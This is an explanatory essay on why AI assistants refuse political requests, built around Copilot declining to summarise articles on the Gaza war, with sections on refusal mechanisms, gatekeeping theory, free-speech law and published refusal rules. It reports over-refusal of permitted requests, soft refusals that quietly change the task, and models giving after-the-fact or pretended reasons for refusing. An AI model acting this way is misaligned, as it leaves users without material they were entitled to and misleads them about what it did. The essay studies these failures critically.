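# Political effects of AI refusals: how declining to reproduce social and political texts shapes what users read and learn

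## What is a refusal, and which political requests do assistants refuse?

ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot are AI assistants, products that let people use a large language model. The model is a system that has learned from an enormous body of text how to produce more of it, and one model can power many products. People ask assistants to summarise news articles, translate speeches, explain wars and draft letters to politicians. Assistants usually do what people ask, but sometimes they decline. When the material is political, critics complain that a company has interfered with readers' access to things they had every right to read. Judging that complaint requires knowing what happened inside the product and what the reader didn't receive.

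*Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes a refusal by Microsoft's Copilot. While reading about the Gaza war, Kariema El Touny asked it to summarise two documents that were free to read online. One was an article in +972 Magazine, an independent non-profit outlet, about Lavender, an AI system that according to the magazine directed Israeli bombing in Gaza. The other was *Deadly Algorithms*, a report on AI in the same war by the SETA Foundation, a think tank. Copilot declined, citing "blocked content", and declined again when she retried before submitting her paper, in case the first refusal had been a glitch. When she asked why, it did not say who had blocked the content or on what grounds, and it gave a more detailed reason only after further prompting. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, all summarised the documents without a warning.

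We cannot tell from one user's experience on one topic how often Copilot declines such requests, or whether it would also have declined to summarise an article defending the Israeli army. The other assistants' answers show that the documents could be summarised. El Touny reads the refusal as a company's decision about a sensitive geopolitical subject, and says it felt closer to censorship than to protection. She may be right, but a refusal can come from several parts of a product, and not all of them involve a decision about the subject.

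### Where a refusal can arise

Models learn to refuse mostly after their initial training, when developers train them to follow instructions rather than just continue text. In one common step, people or other models write sample requests with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. If a sample answer is a refusal, the model learns to refuse similar requests. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) collected more than 8,600 such refusals from public datasets.

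In another step, raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the model is trained to give answers more like it. The raters may be people, or another model working from a list of principles. If they keep preferring cautious answers about wars, the model becomes cautious about wars, including the one in Gaza, even if nobody has written a rule about it. Von Recum and colleagues note that in one early project the raters implicitly decided what "harmless" meant, because the developers gave them no clear list of unsafe requests.

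The operator, the company that runs the assistant, can also put instructions before the user's message in a system prompt, which users normally do not see. In February 2025, users of Grok found a line in its system prompt telling the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking, and the company removed it (Fortune, 2025). Users could find the line because xAI lets people inspect Grok's system prompts; if the prompt had been private, they would have seen only Grok's answers.

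Finally, many assistants use separate classifiers to filter the user's message before it reaches the model, or the model's answer before it reaches the user. If a classifier blocks the user's message, the model never receives it. Zeff and Germain suggested in *We Tested AI Censorship* (2024) that this might explain why Gemini declined to answer unusually often.

Copilot has all of these layers. Microsoft (2026) describes them in a transparency note for personal accounts, dated August 2026, which covers a somewhat later product than the one El Touny used. Several input classifiers check the user's prompt, the conversation so far and the system message. Copilot then selects whether to search the web and which of several models should reply, and further classifiers check the output. For work and school accounts, a separate Microsoft support page describes a protection setting, on by default,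 that filters out violence and hate speech, among other things. If an administrator permits it, a user can turn the setting off and summarise material that Copilot had previously blocked. If El Touny was using a work account, that filter is a likely cause, because an article about bombing is full of violence whatever its politics. Copilot's tool for opening web pages and files may instead have failed on these two documents while the other assistants' tools succeeded. The words "blocked content" don't show which explanation is right.

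Researchers have slightly more evidence than users about what causes a refusal. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) sort explicit refusals by form. An error message, or the same canned reply to clearly different questions, suggests a filter, while a refusal worded differently each time suggests training. Recognising a canned reply requires sending many prompts and counting the repeats, but a person who wanted one article summarised has seen only one message. Counting repeats can also mislead, since some older models, including GPT-4o, learned in training to refuse in near-template wording. Noels and colleagues add that outsiders often cannot tell whether anyone intended the result.

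Specialists also have to infer the cause from outputs when an assistant behaves oddly. In May 2025, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers whom 404 Media consulted suspected that the system prompt was the cause. One of them reasoned, sensibly, that changing the model itself would have taken longer and affected only relevant answers.

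### What counts as refusing

A *hard refusal* is an explicit statement that the assistant will not do what the user asked, or an error message or canned text in its place. A *soft refusal* avoids the task without saying so, by changing the subject, the stance or the content. Egyptian Streets (2024) got one of each from the same request. ChatGPT and Gemini had both written condemnations of Russia's policies in Ukraine. When asked to do the same for Israel's war on Gaza, Gemini gave a hard refusal, declining and pointing to Google Search. ChatGPT gave a soft refusal. It wrote a neutral paragraph about a polarising conflict, attributed the condemnation to "critics", and did not tell the user that it had changed the task.

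An *omission* is even harder to notice, because the answer looks complete. Under the Grok instruction about Musk and Trump, a user asking who spreads misinformation could have received a fluent, sourced answer without those two names. Noels and colleagues call this "soft censorship" and give the example of a description of Stalin that leaves out accusations of genocide. They use agreement between models to decide what belongs in an answer. If 80 percent of the models mention a crime or an achievement and one does not, they count an omission. This method is workable, but it defines relevance by what most models mention, and they acknowledge that most of their panel is Western.

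*Over-refusal* is declining a request that the developer's own rules would allow. In an example from Microsoft's note, if a classifier treats prompts containing the word "gay" as potentially offensive, Copilot may block legitimate material about gay people, such as a short history of the campaign for same-sex marriage. The term applies only when the company did not want the refusal, and with political material an outsider often cannot tell whether a refusal was a mistake or company policy.

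How researchers define a refusal affects their results. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it seems helpful but withholds the core of what the user wanted. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge a reply by whether it carries out the task, because models sometimes say they refuse and then comply, or say they will comply and then don't. A study that searches only for phrases like "I can't help with that" will misclassify both kinds of reply.

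### Four kinds of request

El Touny made a *reproduction request*, which asks an assistant to repeat, quote, transcribe, translate or summarise an existing text. The refusal was an inconvenience, since she could still read the article herself in an hour or so. But someone who asks for a translation of a ministry's statement, and does not know the language, may lose the content entirely, and El Touny raises the case of a person whose employer or country offers only Copilot. Reproduction requests also differ from other requests because a faithful answer adds no claim of the assistant's own. For example, a summary of a manifesto does not endorse it. A filter that looks for violent or hateful language is poorly suited to separating quotation from endorsement, since a hateful sentence contains the same words when a historian quotes it.

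Other users ask for facts, and refusing them withholds the information itself. In 2024, 404 Media found that Gemini would not answer "where is Gaza?" but would answer "where is Tel Aviv?". Any map shows where Gaza is, but people who ask factual questions generally don't know the answer, so they have trouble noticing what is missing from an evasive or incomplete reply. A reader who asks for a summary of a particular article at least knows that the article exists.

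When an assistant refuses to write new advocacy, such as the condemnation that Egyptian Streets wanted or a speech against a tax, the person asking loses its help but can still write the text alone, perhaps less well. The refusal doesn't make existing information harder to find. Readers lose something only indirectly, if the text is never written.

Users also ask for the model's opinion. Zeff and Germain asked five chatbots questions including "Is Donald Trump a Fascist?", which only Gemini declined to answer. Of the four kinds of refusal, this seems the least harmful, because the user misses only the opinion of a commercial product, and many people would prefer that such products not give one. The refusal is more serious when the reply also leaves out the evidence a reader would need to form a judgment. Requests for opinion can also be hard to distinguish from requests for fact. "Do undocumented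 immigrants help America's GDP?", which Gemini also declined to answer, sounds like a request for a political opinion but is largely an empirical question for economists.

### "Should not", "cannot" and the reasons models give

Von Recum and colleagues classify refusals by the reason for them. "Should not" refusals are based on an operator's instruction, the law, privacy, or the harm or offence an answer might cause. "Cannot" refusals occur because the model lacks a tool or a skill, the question makes no sense, or the information is missing, for instance because the event happened after training ended. The difference is large for a political reader, since an assistant that says nothing about last week's vote may have no information about it, or may be withholding it because of a rule or a habit.

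In practice, it is hard to tell whether an assistant is unable to answer or is following a rule against answering. Four people independently labelled 501 refusals for von Recum and colleagues, and all four chose the same single category in only 27 percent of cases, partly because many refusals gave a vague reason or none. The sample deliberately favoured unusual refusals, so ordinary ones are probably clearer. A claimed inability can also conceal a rule. When Noels and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident and Nobel laureate, it replied that it "cannot answer that question" and described itself as helpful and harmless, which seems unlikely to reflect a gap in knowledge. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a long interaction with one model, which refused to do things in policy-sensitive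 areas that it had shown it could do elsewhere. The study is exploratory and covers only that case.

An assistant's own explanation for a refusal, which El Touny asked for, is weak evidence of the real reason. Li and colleagues sent the same 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. Of these refusals, 70 percent cited ethics, 23 percent gave no reason, 6 percent cited a policy and 1 percent cited an inability. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92 percent of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 percent of its own. Because every model received the same requests, differences this large seem to reflect the style each developer gives its models. Developers' training and policies presumably caused nearly all of these refusals, but very few refusals mention them.

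Research on models' internals gives a further reason for doubt. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared three small open models' internal activity on prompts that called for a refusal with their activity on near-identical prompts that did not. The activity shifted in much the same direction whether the problem was missing knowledge or safety. The similarity between the two directions peaked at between 0.70 and 0.79 depending on the model, where 1 would mean they were identical. Features specific to one type of refusal emerged mainly in the later layers. Son and colleagues call this pattern "commit-then-specify" because the model first commits to refusing and the grounds come afterwards. It is not yet known whether large commercial models work the same way on political requests.

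According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), a chat model that does not reason step by step must decide whether to refuse before it produces its first word, so any explanation it gives comes after the decision. The paper found that when a model writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning influences whether it refuses. That reasoning is therefore better evidence of why the model refused than a justification the user requests later.

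Models' accounts of themselves still have some value. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, had four models predict whether they would refuse a request and then sent the same request in a fresh conversation. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, predicted correctly 95.7 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to about 78 percent on requests that it refused only some of the time, a group that may well include requests for contested political material. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations help others predict their behaviour, although about 7 percent of explanations from leading models misled every predictor. However, predicting a refusal correctly does not establish its cause, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes checking explanations against a model's real reasoning as an "open validation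 problem".

All of these studies concern decisions made by the model itself. If a separate filter stopped the request, the model may have no record of what the filter did and can only offer a plausible explanation. Something similar happened in August 2025, when X suspended Grok's account. VICE reported that Grok gave several conflicting explanations, including that it had accused Israel and the United States of genocide. Musk called the suspension a "dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why" it happened. Musk is not a neutral source, but he was probably right on the last point, since an account suspension happens outside the model.

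In El Touny's case, asking Copilot more questions would therefore settle little. Changing one thing at a time would be more informative. A tester could paste in the article's text instead of linking to it, remove the most violent passages, switch off the content filter on an account that allows it, or request a summary of an equally violent article about a different war.

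## Why do critics call refusals a form of gatekeeping?

*Gatekeeping* means deciding which information passes through a channel to its audience. Critics apply the word to assistants because a refusal like the one El Touny got from Copilot puts a company's product between a reader and an article. Media researchers have used the concept since the mid-twentieth century and took it from a study of how American families got their food.

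### From kitchens to search engines

In 1942, the psychologist Kurt Lewin and his team interviewed 107 housewives in a Midwestern town. In *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change* (1943), Lewin described each route food took to the table, such as the shop, the garden or home canning, as a channel. At certain points in a channel, a person he called the gatekeeper decides whether the food moves on. The gatekeeper in these families was usually the wife, so anyone who wanted to change what the family ate had to persuade her.

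Lewin added that when a channel closes, researchers must find out which other channels open or get used more. Families who find it hard to cook at home, for instance, may eat in restaurants more often. A closed channel therefore doesn't show that anyone goes without what it supplied. Lewin could also assume that the family would eat most of the food that reached the table, but people ignore or forget much of the news that reaches them.

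Lewin later remarked that news also passes through gates, and the journalism researcher David Manning White studied one of them in *The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964), first published in 1950. His subject, whom he called "Mr. Gates", was a newspaper editor who chose which news-agency stories to print. For a week in February 1949, Mr. Gates kept every story he rejected and wrote his reason on it at the end of the night. He used about a tenth of what arrived. Some of his reasons were openly political, such as "He's too Red", and White concluded that the selection of news was highly subjective.

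White's counts only modestly support this conclusion. Of roughly 1,330 recorded reasons, 640 concerned lack of space. Reese and Ballinger (2001), in *The Roots of a Sociology of News*, point out that many of the others concerned style, and that Mr. Gates was mostly choosing between similar reports from competing agencies. A later study of sixteen such editors found that they made much the same choices. White probably overstated the power of one man's opinions.

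Still, the recorded reasons may not always have been the real ones. One evening Mr. Gates rejected the same story from all three agencies. In it, an American cardinal complained that the agencies were not telling readers about restrictions on reporters at the trial of Cardinal József Mindszenty. On one copy Mr. Gates wrote "No space—pure propaganda", which fits two categories of reason. He also told White that he was prejudiced against "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome".

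In *Shaping the web* (2007, first published in 2000), Introna and Nissenbaum extended this criticism to search engines. They argued that search engines systematically exclude some sites and favour others, partly by design and partly by accident, and they wanted public oversight and openness about how ranking worked. Granka, who was affiliated with Stanford and Google, replied in *The Politics of Search* (2010) that somebody has to select from so many pages, so what matters is who does it and how ethically. Granka added that a search engine applies general rules to every query, while an editor decides case by case. *Does Google shape what we know?* goes further and holds that search engines only direct people's attention to content that others provide.

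It is harder to defend an assistant this way, because it writes the text that the user reads. According to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2026), chatbots "generate and frame" information as well as curating it. A summary of an existing article is an intermediate case, because the assistant puts a journalist's content into its own words. Limited space is also a poor excuse for most refusals. An editor who prints one story has to leave out another, and a search engine can put only one page first, but Copilot could have summarised the article about Lavender without dropping anything else. A company that refuses needs another reason, such as safety, legal risk or its reputation.

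Assistants can also act as gatekeepers when they do answer. Kuai, Brantner and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbot accountability in the age of algorithmic gatekeeping*, asked Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election in five languages and found that its accuracy and use of sources varied considerably by language. Some users could therefore have received a worse answer because of the language they used, without being refused.

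### The argument, step by step

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, write that the moderation of models "functions as a gatekeeper" and can shape public understanding. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People get political information through assistants.
2. Developers and operators settle which requests the assistants serve.
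3. Those choices vary with the political content of the request.
4. People whose requests an assistant refuses often do not get the material elsewhere.
5. So refusals change what people read and learn.

Testing the first premise requires surveys or usage records that measure political information separately. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) cites a poll in which 60 percent of Americans said they use AI to find information, but that figure covers information of any kind, including recipes.

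The evidence for the second premise consists of company policies, system prompts, training methods and the laws that companies must follow. The premise is plainly true in a broad sense, because developers and operators control every layer where a refusal can arise. But they don't choose every result, as over-refusals show.

For the third premise, researchers need *paired prompts*, two requests that differ only in the political side, person or country named. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, gives an example. According to Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. A single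 pair could be a fluke, so a convincing *audit* (a study that sends many prepared requests to models and records the replies) repeats the comparison over many subjects. If the requests are for existing texts, the two texts must also be about equally violent or insulting. Otherwise a researcher may mistake a violence filter for a political preference.

Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024), who write for the advocacy group The Future of Free Speech, made an early attempt at such a comparison. They asked six chatbots for the main arguments behind controversial claims, such as that transgender women should not compete in women's tournaments, and for Facebook posts supporting and opposing them. The chatbots refused more than 40 percent of the prompts and would often argue one side but not the other. The researchers call their evidence of one-sidedness anecdotal. Newer models have replaced the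 ones they tested, and most of the prompts asked for new advocacy, so the result is little evidence of whether an assistant will summarise an existing article.

The fourth premise is about people, so prompting a model cannot establish it. Researchers would have to observe whether users respond to a refusal by rewording the request, opening another assistant, searching for the original or giving up. The most direct evidence for the conclusion would be an experiment that randomly assigns some people to an assistant that refuses and others to one that answers, and later tests what both groups know.

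An assistant that refused political requests at random would still change what people read, so critics need uneven refusals only to show that the effect favours somebody. The company's control over refusals matters mainly for deciding whom to hold responsible. The effect depends on people bringing political questions to assistants and not finding the material elsewhere. If both happen, some people read less of what they asked for. They don't necessarily learn less, because they might not have read, believed or remembered the answer.

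The effect of refusals depends on which subjects they concern as well as how many there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant refuses 20 of every 1,000 political requests, and that three-quarters of those users find the material elsewhere. The other five never read what they wanted. This would be hard to notice if their requests were spread over every political subject, but it could matter a good deal to people trying to follow a war if all five requests were about that war. The *refusal rate*, the share of requests that the assistant refuses, would be the same in both cases.

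### Editors, platforms, search engines and assistants

How well the older theory fits depends on what a refusal has in common with the decisions that media researchers already study.

| Decision | What it applies to | Who can notice it | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor rejects a story | One story | Newsroom staff, and people who read other papers | One newspaper's readers |
| A platform deletes a post | One post, and sometimes copies of it | The author, and anyone who looks for the post | One platform's users |
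| A search engine demotes a page | One page or site | The site's owner, if visits fall | People who search for related terms |
| An assistant refuses a request | A request, whatever text it involves | The user who made it | Possibly every product that uses the same model |

The entries for assistants draw largely on *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which describes developers as a new kind of intermediary. Platforms control whether posts can circulate. Because developers decide what kinds of help a general-purpose system will give, their restrictions can reach private tasks that platforms never moderated, such as translating a leaflet or drafting an invitation to a meeting, and even texts that nobody has written yet.

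Refusals are easier to get around than deletions. A user can reword a request, paste in the text instead of a link or ask for one paragraph at a time, and the assistant may then comply. Rewording a search won't bring back a deleted post. So when an assistant refuses to summarise an article, we can conclude only that this request failed, not that the company has blocked the article.

Refusals are also harder to see than deletions. People whose posts are deleted can usually find out and protest, but the journalists at +972 Magazine had no way of knowing that Copilot had declined to summarise their article until El Touny wrote about it. Liu and colleagues note that outsiders can find and count deleted posts, while only the person who made the request sees a refusal.

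That is true of refusals in ordinary use, but assistants are in one respect easier to study than editors. White depended on an editor who was willing to fill a box with rejected copy and spend up to two hours a night annotating it. Anyone with an account can send an assistant the same article a hundred times, and Dai and colleagues built a system that repeats its tests every two weeks. Auditors can't see from outside how often real users make such requests, which they would need to know to estimate the effect on the public.

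The most worrying difference is reach. Mr. Gates chose the front page for about 30,000 families. If a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, every company that builds on the model may inherit those refusals. Liu and colleagues contrast this with a filter on the developer's own service, which affects only that service. In an interview with Big Think, Mchangama worries that a few companies' limits could carry over into search, email and word processing. A company that adopts a model can retrain it or give it different instructions, so it won't necessarily inherit the refusals, but it may not know about them.

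Competition limits the damage only if assistants refuse different things. When Copilot declined El Touny's request, three other assistants did what she asked. But the sixteen editors made very similar choices, which shows that having many gatekeepers doesn't guarantee much variety.

### Isn't the text a search away?

Defenders of the companies can point out that a refusal removes nothing from the internet. El Touny's two documents were free to read both before and after Copilot refused. An assistant that won't summarise a page seems a minor obstacle compared with a government that blocks a website.

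Critics reply that small obstacles deter people. *Friction* is extra time or effort that keeps people from information that is still available. Liu and colleagues cite research on Chinese censorship which found that friction puts off many users even when determined ones get through. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which Barthold discusses, the US post office withheld a Chinese magazine from Corliss Lamont unless he returned a postcard saying that he wanted it. The Supreme Court held that this requirement unconstitutionally limited his right to receive it. The case shows that a burden can infringe a right even when the material is still obtainable. It doesn't show how many readers a burden deters, and the burden came from a government.

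The objection is strong when an assistant openly refuses to summarise a named article written in the user's own language. It is much weaker when the user needs a translation, and it fails for many soft refusals and omissions, because people don't search for what they don't know they have missed.

### May a company decline to speak?

A developer may claim the same freedom as a newspaper, which does not have to print every story it receives. Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, makes this case under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. Barthold argues that a company exercises editorial control when it selects training data, sets training goals and designs guardrails, much as an editor or parade organiser does. The argument relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about how social media companies moderate posts.

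The law is less settled than this suggests. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida declined to dismiss the claims against the chatbot company Character.AI on First Amendment grounds. It said the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. The case later settled. That court and Justice Amy Coney Barrett have suggested that protection may depend on a human making an expressive choice about the output. Barthold thinks this test is legally wrong and unworkable in practice. If courts adopted it, a refusal that follows a written policy would have a stronger claim to protection than one caused by a filter error.

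Barthold's other argument is based on the listener's right to receive information. The Supreme Court has repeatedly recognised this right, including for people who wanted to hear from door-to-door leafleters, foreign communists and advertisers. In all the cases Barthold lists, a government or a public school board restricted the information. These cases don't help users whose requests an assistant refuses, because the First Amendment doesn't oblige Microsoft to summarise anything. It would protect Microsoft, and indirectly its users, against a state that tried to dictate which summaries Copilot may give.

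A government can also cause refusals indirectly, by making distributors liable for what they carry. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that held booksellers responsible for obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The Court reasoned that booksellers who feared prosecution would stock fewer books, so the public would lose lawful ones too. Legal scholars call this *collateral censorship*. Dai and colleagues observed GPT-5 refusing to repeat a Wikipedia article about sexual misconduct allegations on the ground that it could be defamatory. This may be a similar case, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether fear of lawsuits shaped the refusal.

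Informal pressure is harder to judge. In *Don't Jawbone AI Companies*, Mchangama objects to officials who use threats and public shaming to influence what people can get from AI. One of his examples is a Dutch regulator's warning, before a national election, that chatbots gave biased voting advice. Publishing such a warning seems reasonable, but the easiest way for a company to respond is to make its assistant refuse all questions about voting.

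Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt judge the companies by international human rights standards, under which restrictions on speech should be clear and proportionate. They found that the six chatbots' rules on hate speech and disinformation were vague, and that the hate speech rules seemed even stricter than those of social media companies. They consider this extra strictness hard to justify, because a chatbot's reply to one person usually reaches fewer people than a public post. Human rights treaties bind states and not companies, so the argument supports better policies but doesn't give users a claim they could take to court. This limited argument is persuasive, because a company with a right to refuse can still tell people what its rules are.

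A legal right to refuse may protect a company from punishment, but it doesn't weaken the gatekeeping argument, because users still miss what the company withholds. Mr. Gates was entitled to throw the cardinal's complaint away, and his readers still missed it. Companies that claim editorial control concede part of the critics' case, since an editor is a gatekeeper by definition.

### Is "censorship" the right word?

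Many critics go beyond "gatekeeping" and call refusals "censorship", which suggests deliberate suppression. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, uses the word for models' reluctance to criticise repressive governments, but reports that the Oversight Board could not determine the cause. The Board's own phrase is "censorship-by-proxy". Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought* uses "self-censorship" instead, on the theory that companies refuse because they fear lawsuits and bad press.

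Politicians use the word "censorship" even more broadly. In 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, complained of "censorship targeted at our President" because chatbots had given unflattering answers about Trump, though they had not refused to answer. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* ridiculed the complaint. The ridicule was partly fair, because if "censorship" means both refusing to answer and giving an unwelcome answer, readers can't tell which one happened.

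In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) try to test for censorship, which they define as refusals that come from suppressing politically sensitive content rather than from preventing harm. They extracted topics from politically sensitive prompts and asked models only whether they could answer questions about those topics. Since this requests nothing dangerous, they count a refusal as censorship. The method catches models that avoid a subject altogether, but it can't reveal a motive, because a crude filter that reacts to the word "massacre" would produce the same refusal with no political aim.

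The objection about intent is therefore a good reason not to use the word in most cases where the cause is unknown, including El Touny's. But it doesn't defeat the argument, because none of the premises is about intent. Introna and Nissenbaum included accidental exclusions in their criticism of search engines, and White thought an editor might shape what a town believed without knowing it.

White later told Reese and Ballinger that in 1947 he had edited a conservative columnist for a newspaper in Peoria, Illinois, and that the columns kept getting shorter. When his boss asked why, White said he was sparing the readers' feelings. He realised only afterwards that his own liberal politics had probably guided the cuts.

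The remedy depends on the intent behind the refusal. If a filter blocked a text by mistake, engineers can fix it, and the company will probably welcome the report. If the company meant to refuse, critics have to persuade it to change its policy or at least publish it. If a government demanded the refusal, "censorship" is the ordinary and accurate word, and the company may not be free to change anything.

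## Who decides what an assistant will refuse?

Companies make most of the rules about what an assistant will refuse, and several now publish them. Governments make others. China's regulators set targets for how often a model must refuse, and the US government writes conditions into its contracts with AI suppliers. When Copilot refuses to summarise articles about the Gaza war, a user who wants that changed has to persuade whoever made the rule, if a rule caused the refusal.

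### What companies have published

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets out its rules in a document called the Model Spec. The defaults in the first version, from May 2024, included "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. A model could follow both by declining to discuss politics at all. The February 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), rules this out. It includes a rule headed "No topic is off limits" and treats refusing to engage with a controversial subject as one way a model might push an agenda. OpenAI's announcement of the change, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, makes an exception for significant harm, such as helping terrorists. The model must also not help with the targeted manipulation of political views.

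thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a separate rule for reproduction requests: "Comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content". This covers translating or summarising text that the user puts into the conversation. Text that the user only links to doesn't get the same protection, so if ChatGPT refuses a request, the user has a better claim under OpenAI's rules after pasting the article in.

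"No topic is off limits" is only a guideline, the lowest level of rule in OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which nobody can override, from defaults that users and outside developers can change. A bank that builds an assistant on OpenAI's model can reasonably limit it to banking, but a news site or a ministry could just as easily tell its own assistant to avoid an awkward subject.

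Anthropic, which makes Claude, loosened its rules in two steps. Until September 2025, its usage policy broadly banned customers from using Claude to produce lobbying or campaign material. It then narrowed the ban to deception, disruption of elections and the targeting of voters. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which it uses in training. The constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant who serves people across political divides. It asks for balanced information on contested questions, but warns against "false balance, or cowardice about uncomfortable truths". Claude may decline a task, but it must not deliberately give a weaker answer while pretending to have done its best. That rule would prevent many soft refusals if training reliably produced the behaviour the constitution describes.

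Some refusals don't seem to follow any written rule. Claude Opus 4, which predates both changes, declined to write material criticising a government for the Oversight Board's researchers, on the grounds that the task could "involve me in sensitive political activities that are outside my appropriate role". This sounds more like a general caution picked up in training.

Google's written rules explain even less about refusals. In 2024, Gemini would not say where Gaza is, but Google's guidelines for Gemini don't list politics as a forbidden subject. They cover dangerous activities, gore, incitement and harmful inaccuracies, and the company has said that Gemini should offer several viewpoints on contested political questions. Google separately began restricting election questions in late 2023, but that doesn't explain the Gaza refusal either.

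When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it reported that they refused fewer than 2 percent of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3. Meta chose the prompts, so the figure is better evidence of what the company was aiming for than of what users experience.

xAI went further and had to retreat. In July 2025 it added a line to Grok's system prompt telling the model not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic messages, and xAI took the line out. A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, so a rule of this kind may come and go before any auditor has tested it.

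All of these changes except Google's election restrictions made the rules more permissive. Outsiders can't easily tell why, because AI companies faced three pressures to loosen their rules in 2025. Users had complained for years about needless refusals, competitors were advertising fewer of them, and Republicans who had just taken power in Washington were accusing AI companies of left-wing bias. OpenAI denied that it had changed its rules to please the Trump administration.

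### China's refusal quotas

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been in force since August 15, 2023, and apply to services for the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", and their models must not produce content that, for example, incites people to subvert state power or damages the country's image. Under the Measures, the provider is legally responsible as the producer of what its model writes. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator.

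The Measures don't specify how often a model has to refuse. A technical document called TC260-003, which a national standards committee issued in February 2024, does. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over its role in November 2025 and kept the general approach. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but a company that needs the regulator's approval has little reason to ignore it. Under the 2024 document, the refusal test has four steps:

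1. The company compiles a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse. They must cover 17 risks, with at least 20 questions on each. Eight of the risks concern core socialist values, such as separatism and harm to the national image, and nine are kinds of discrimination.
2. It compiles a second bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer. They cover subjects such as China's political system, culture, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroes, again with at least 20 questions on each.
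3. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank and put them to the model.
4. The model passes if it refuses at least 95 percent of the questions from the first bank and at most 5 percent of those from the second. With samples of 300, that means at least 285 refusals in the first sample and at most 15 in the second.

The second threshold is surprising because it penalises over-refusal. A model that refused every question about Chinese politics would fail, since the second bank must include questions about the political system and history.

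However, the company compiles both banks. It can fill the second with questions that any school textbook answers, such as when the People's Republic was founded. A question about why so many people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961 could plausibly go in either bank, or in neither. If it is in neither, refusing to answer it doesn't affect the model's result in the refusal test. Under the same document, models should answer normally unless a question is clearly extreme or clearly tries to elicit illegal content, but the test doesn't measure how models handle questions in neither bank, which include most of the interesting questions about a country's politics.

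The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that China's internet regulator was also testing companies' models with batches of its own questions. A company that can't predict those questions has another reason to be cautious about borderline ones. Only audits can establish how often Chinese-developed models refuse in practice, including for users abroad.

### What the US government asks of its suppliers

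The federal government uses its purchasing power to influence AI models, but no American law sets a refusal rate. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers models that federal agencies buy. That December, the White House budget office explained how to apply the order in a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). According to the memo, the order requires models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

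Neither principle mentions refusals. A model that declines to discuss affirmative action can't say anything false or partisan about it, so declining looks like a safe way to comply. The memo suggests that agencies ask suppliers for the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. These could expose a model that refuses requests from only one side, but a model that refused both sides equally would pass.

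The memo is more useful on disclosure. Agencies must request the supplier's acceptable use policy, documentation about the model and a way for users to report violations. They may also ask for system prompts, the types of output that filters block and any changes made to comply with another government's regulations. With that information, someone in El Touny's position could probably work out why Copilot had refused, but the memo doesn't require agencies to publish what they receive.

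Enforcement depends on the contract, which should make the requirements important enough that the agency can terminate it if the supplier won't correct a violation. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objects that the memo lets suppliers evaluate themselves and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

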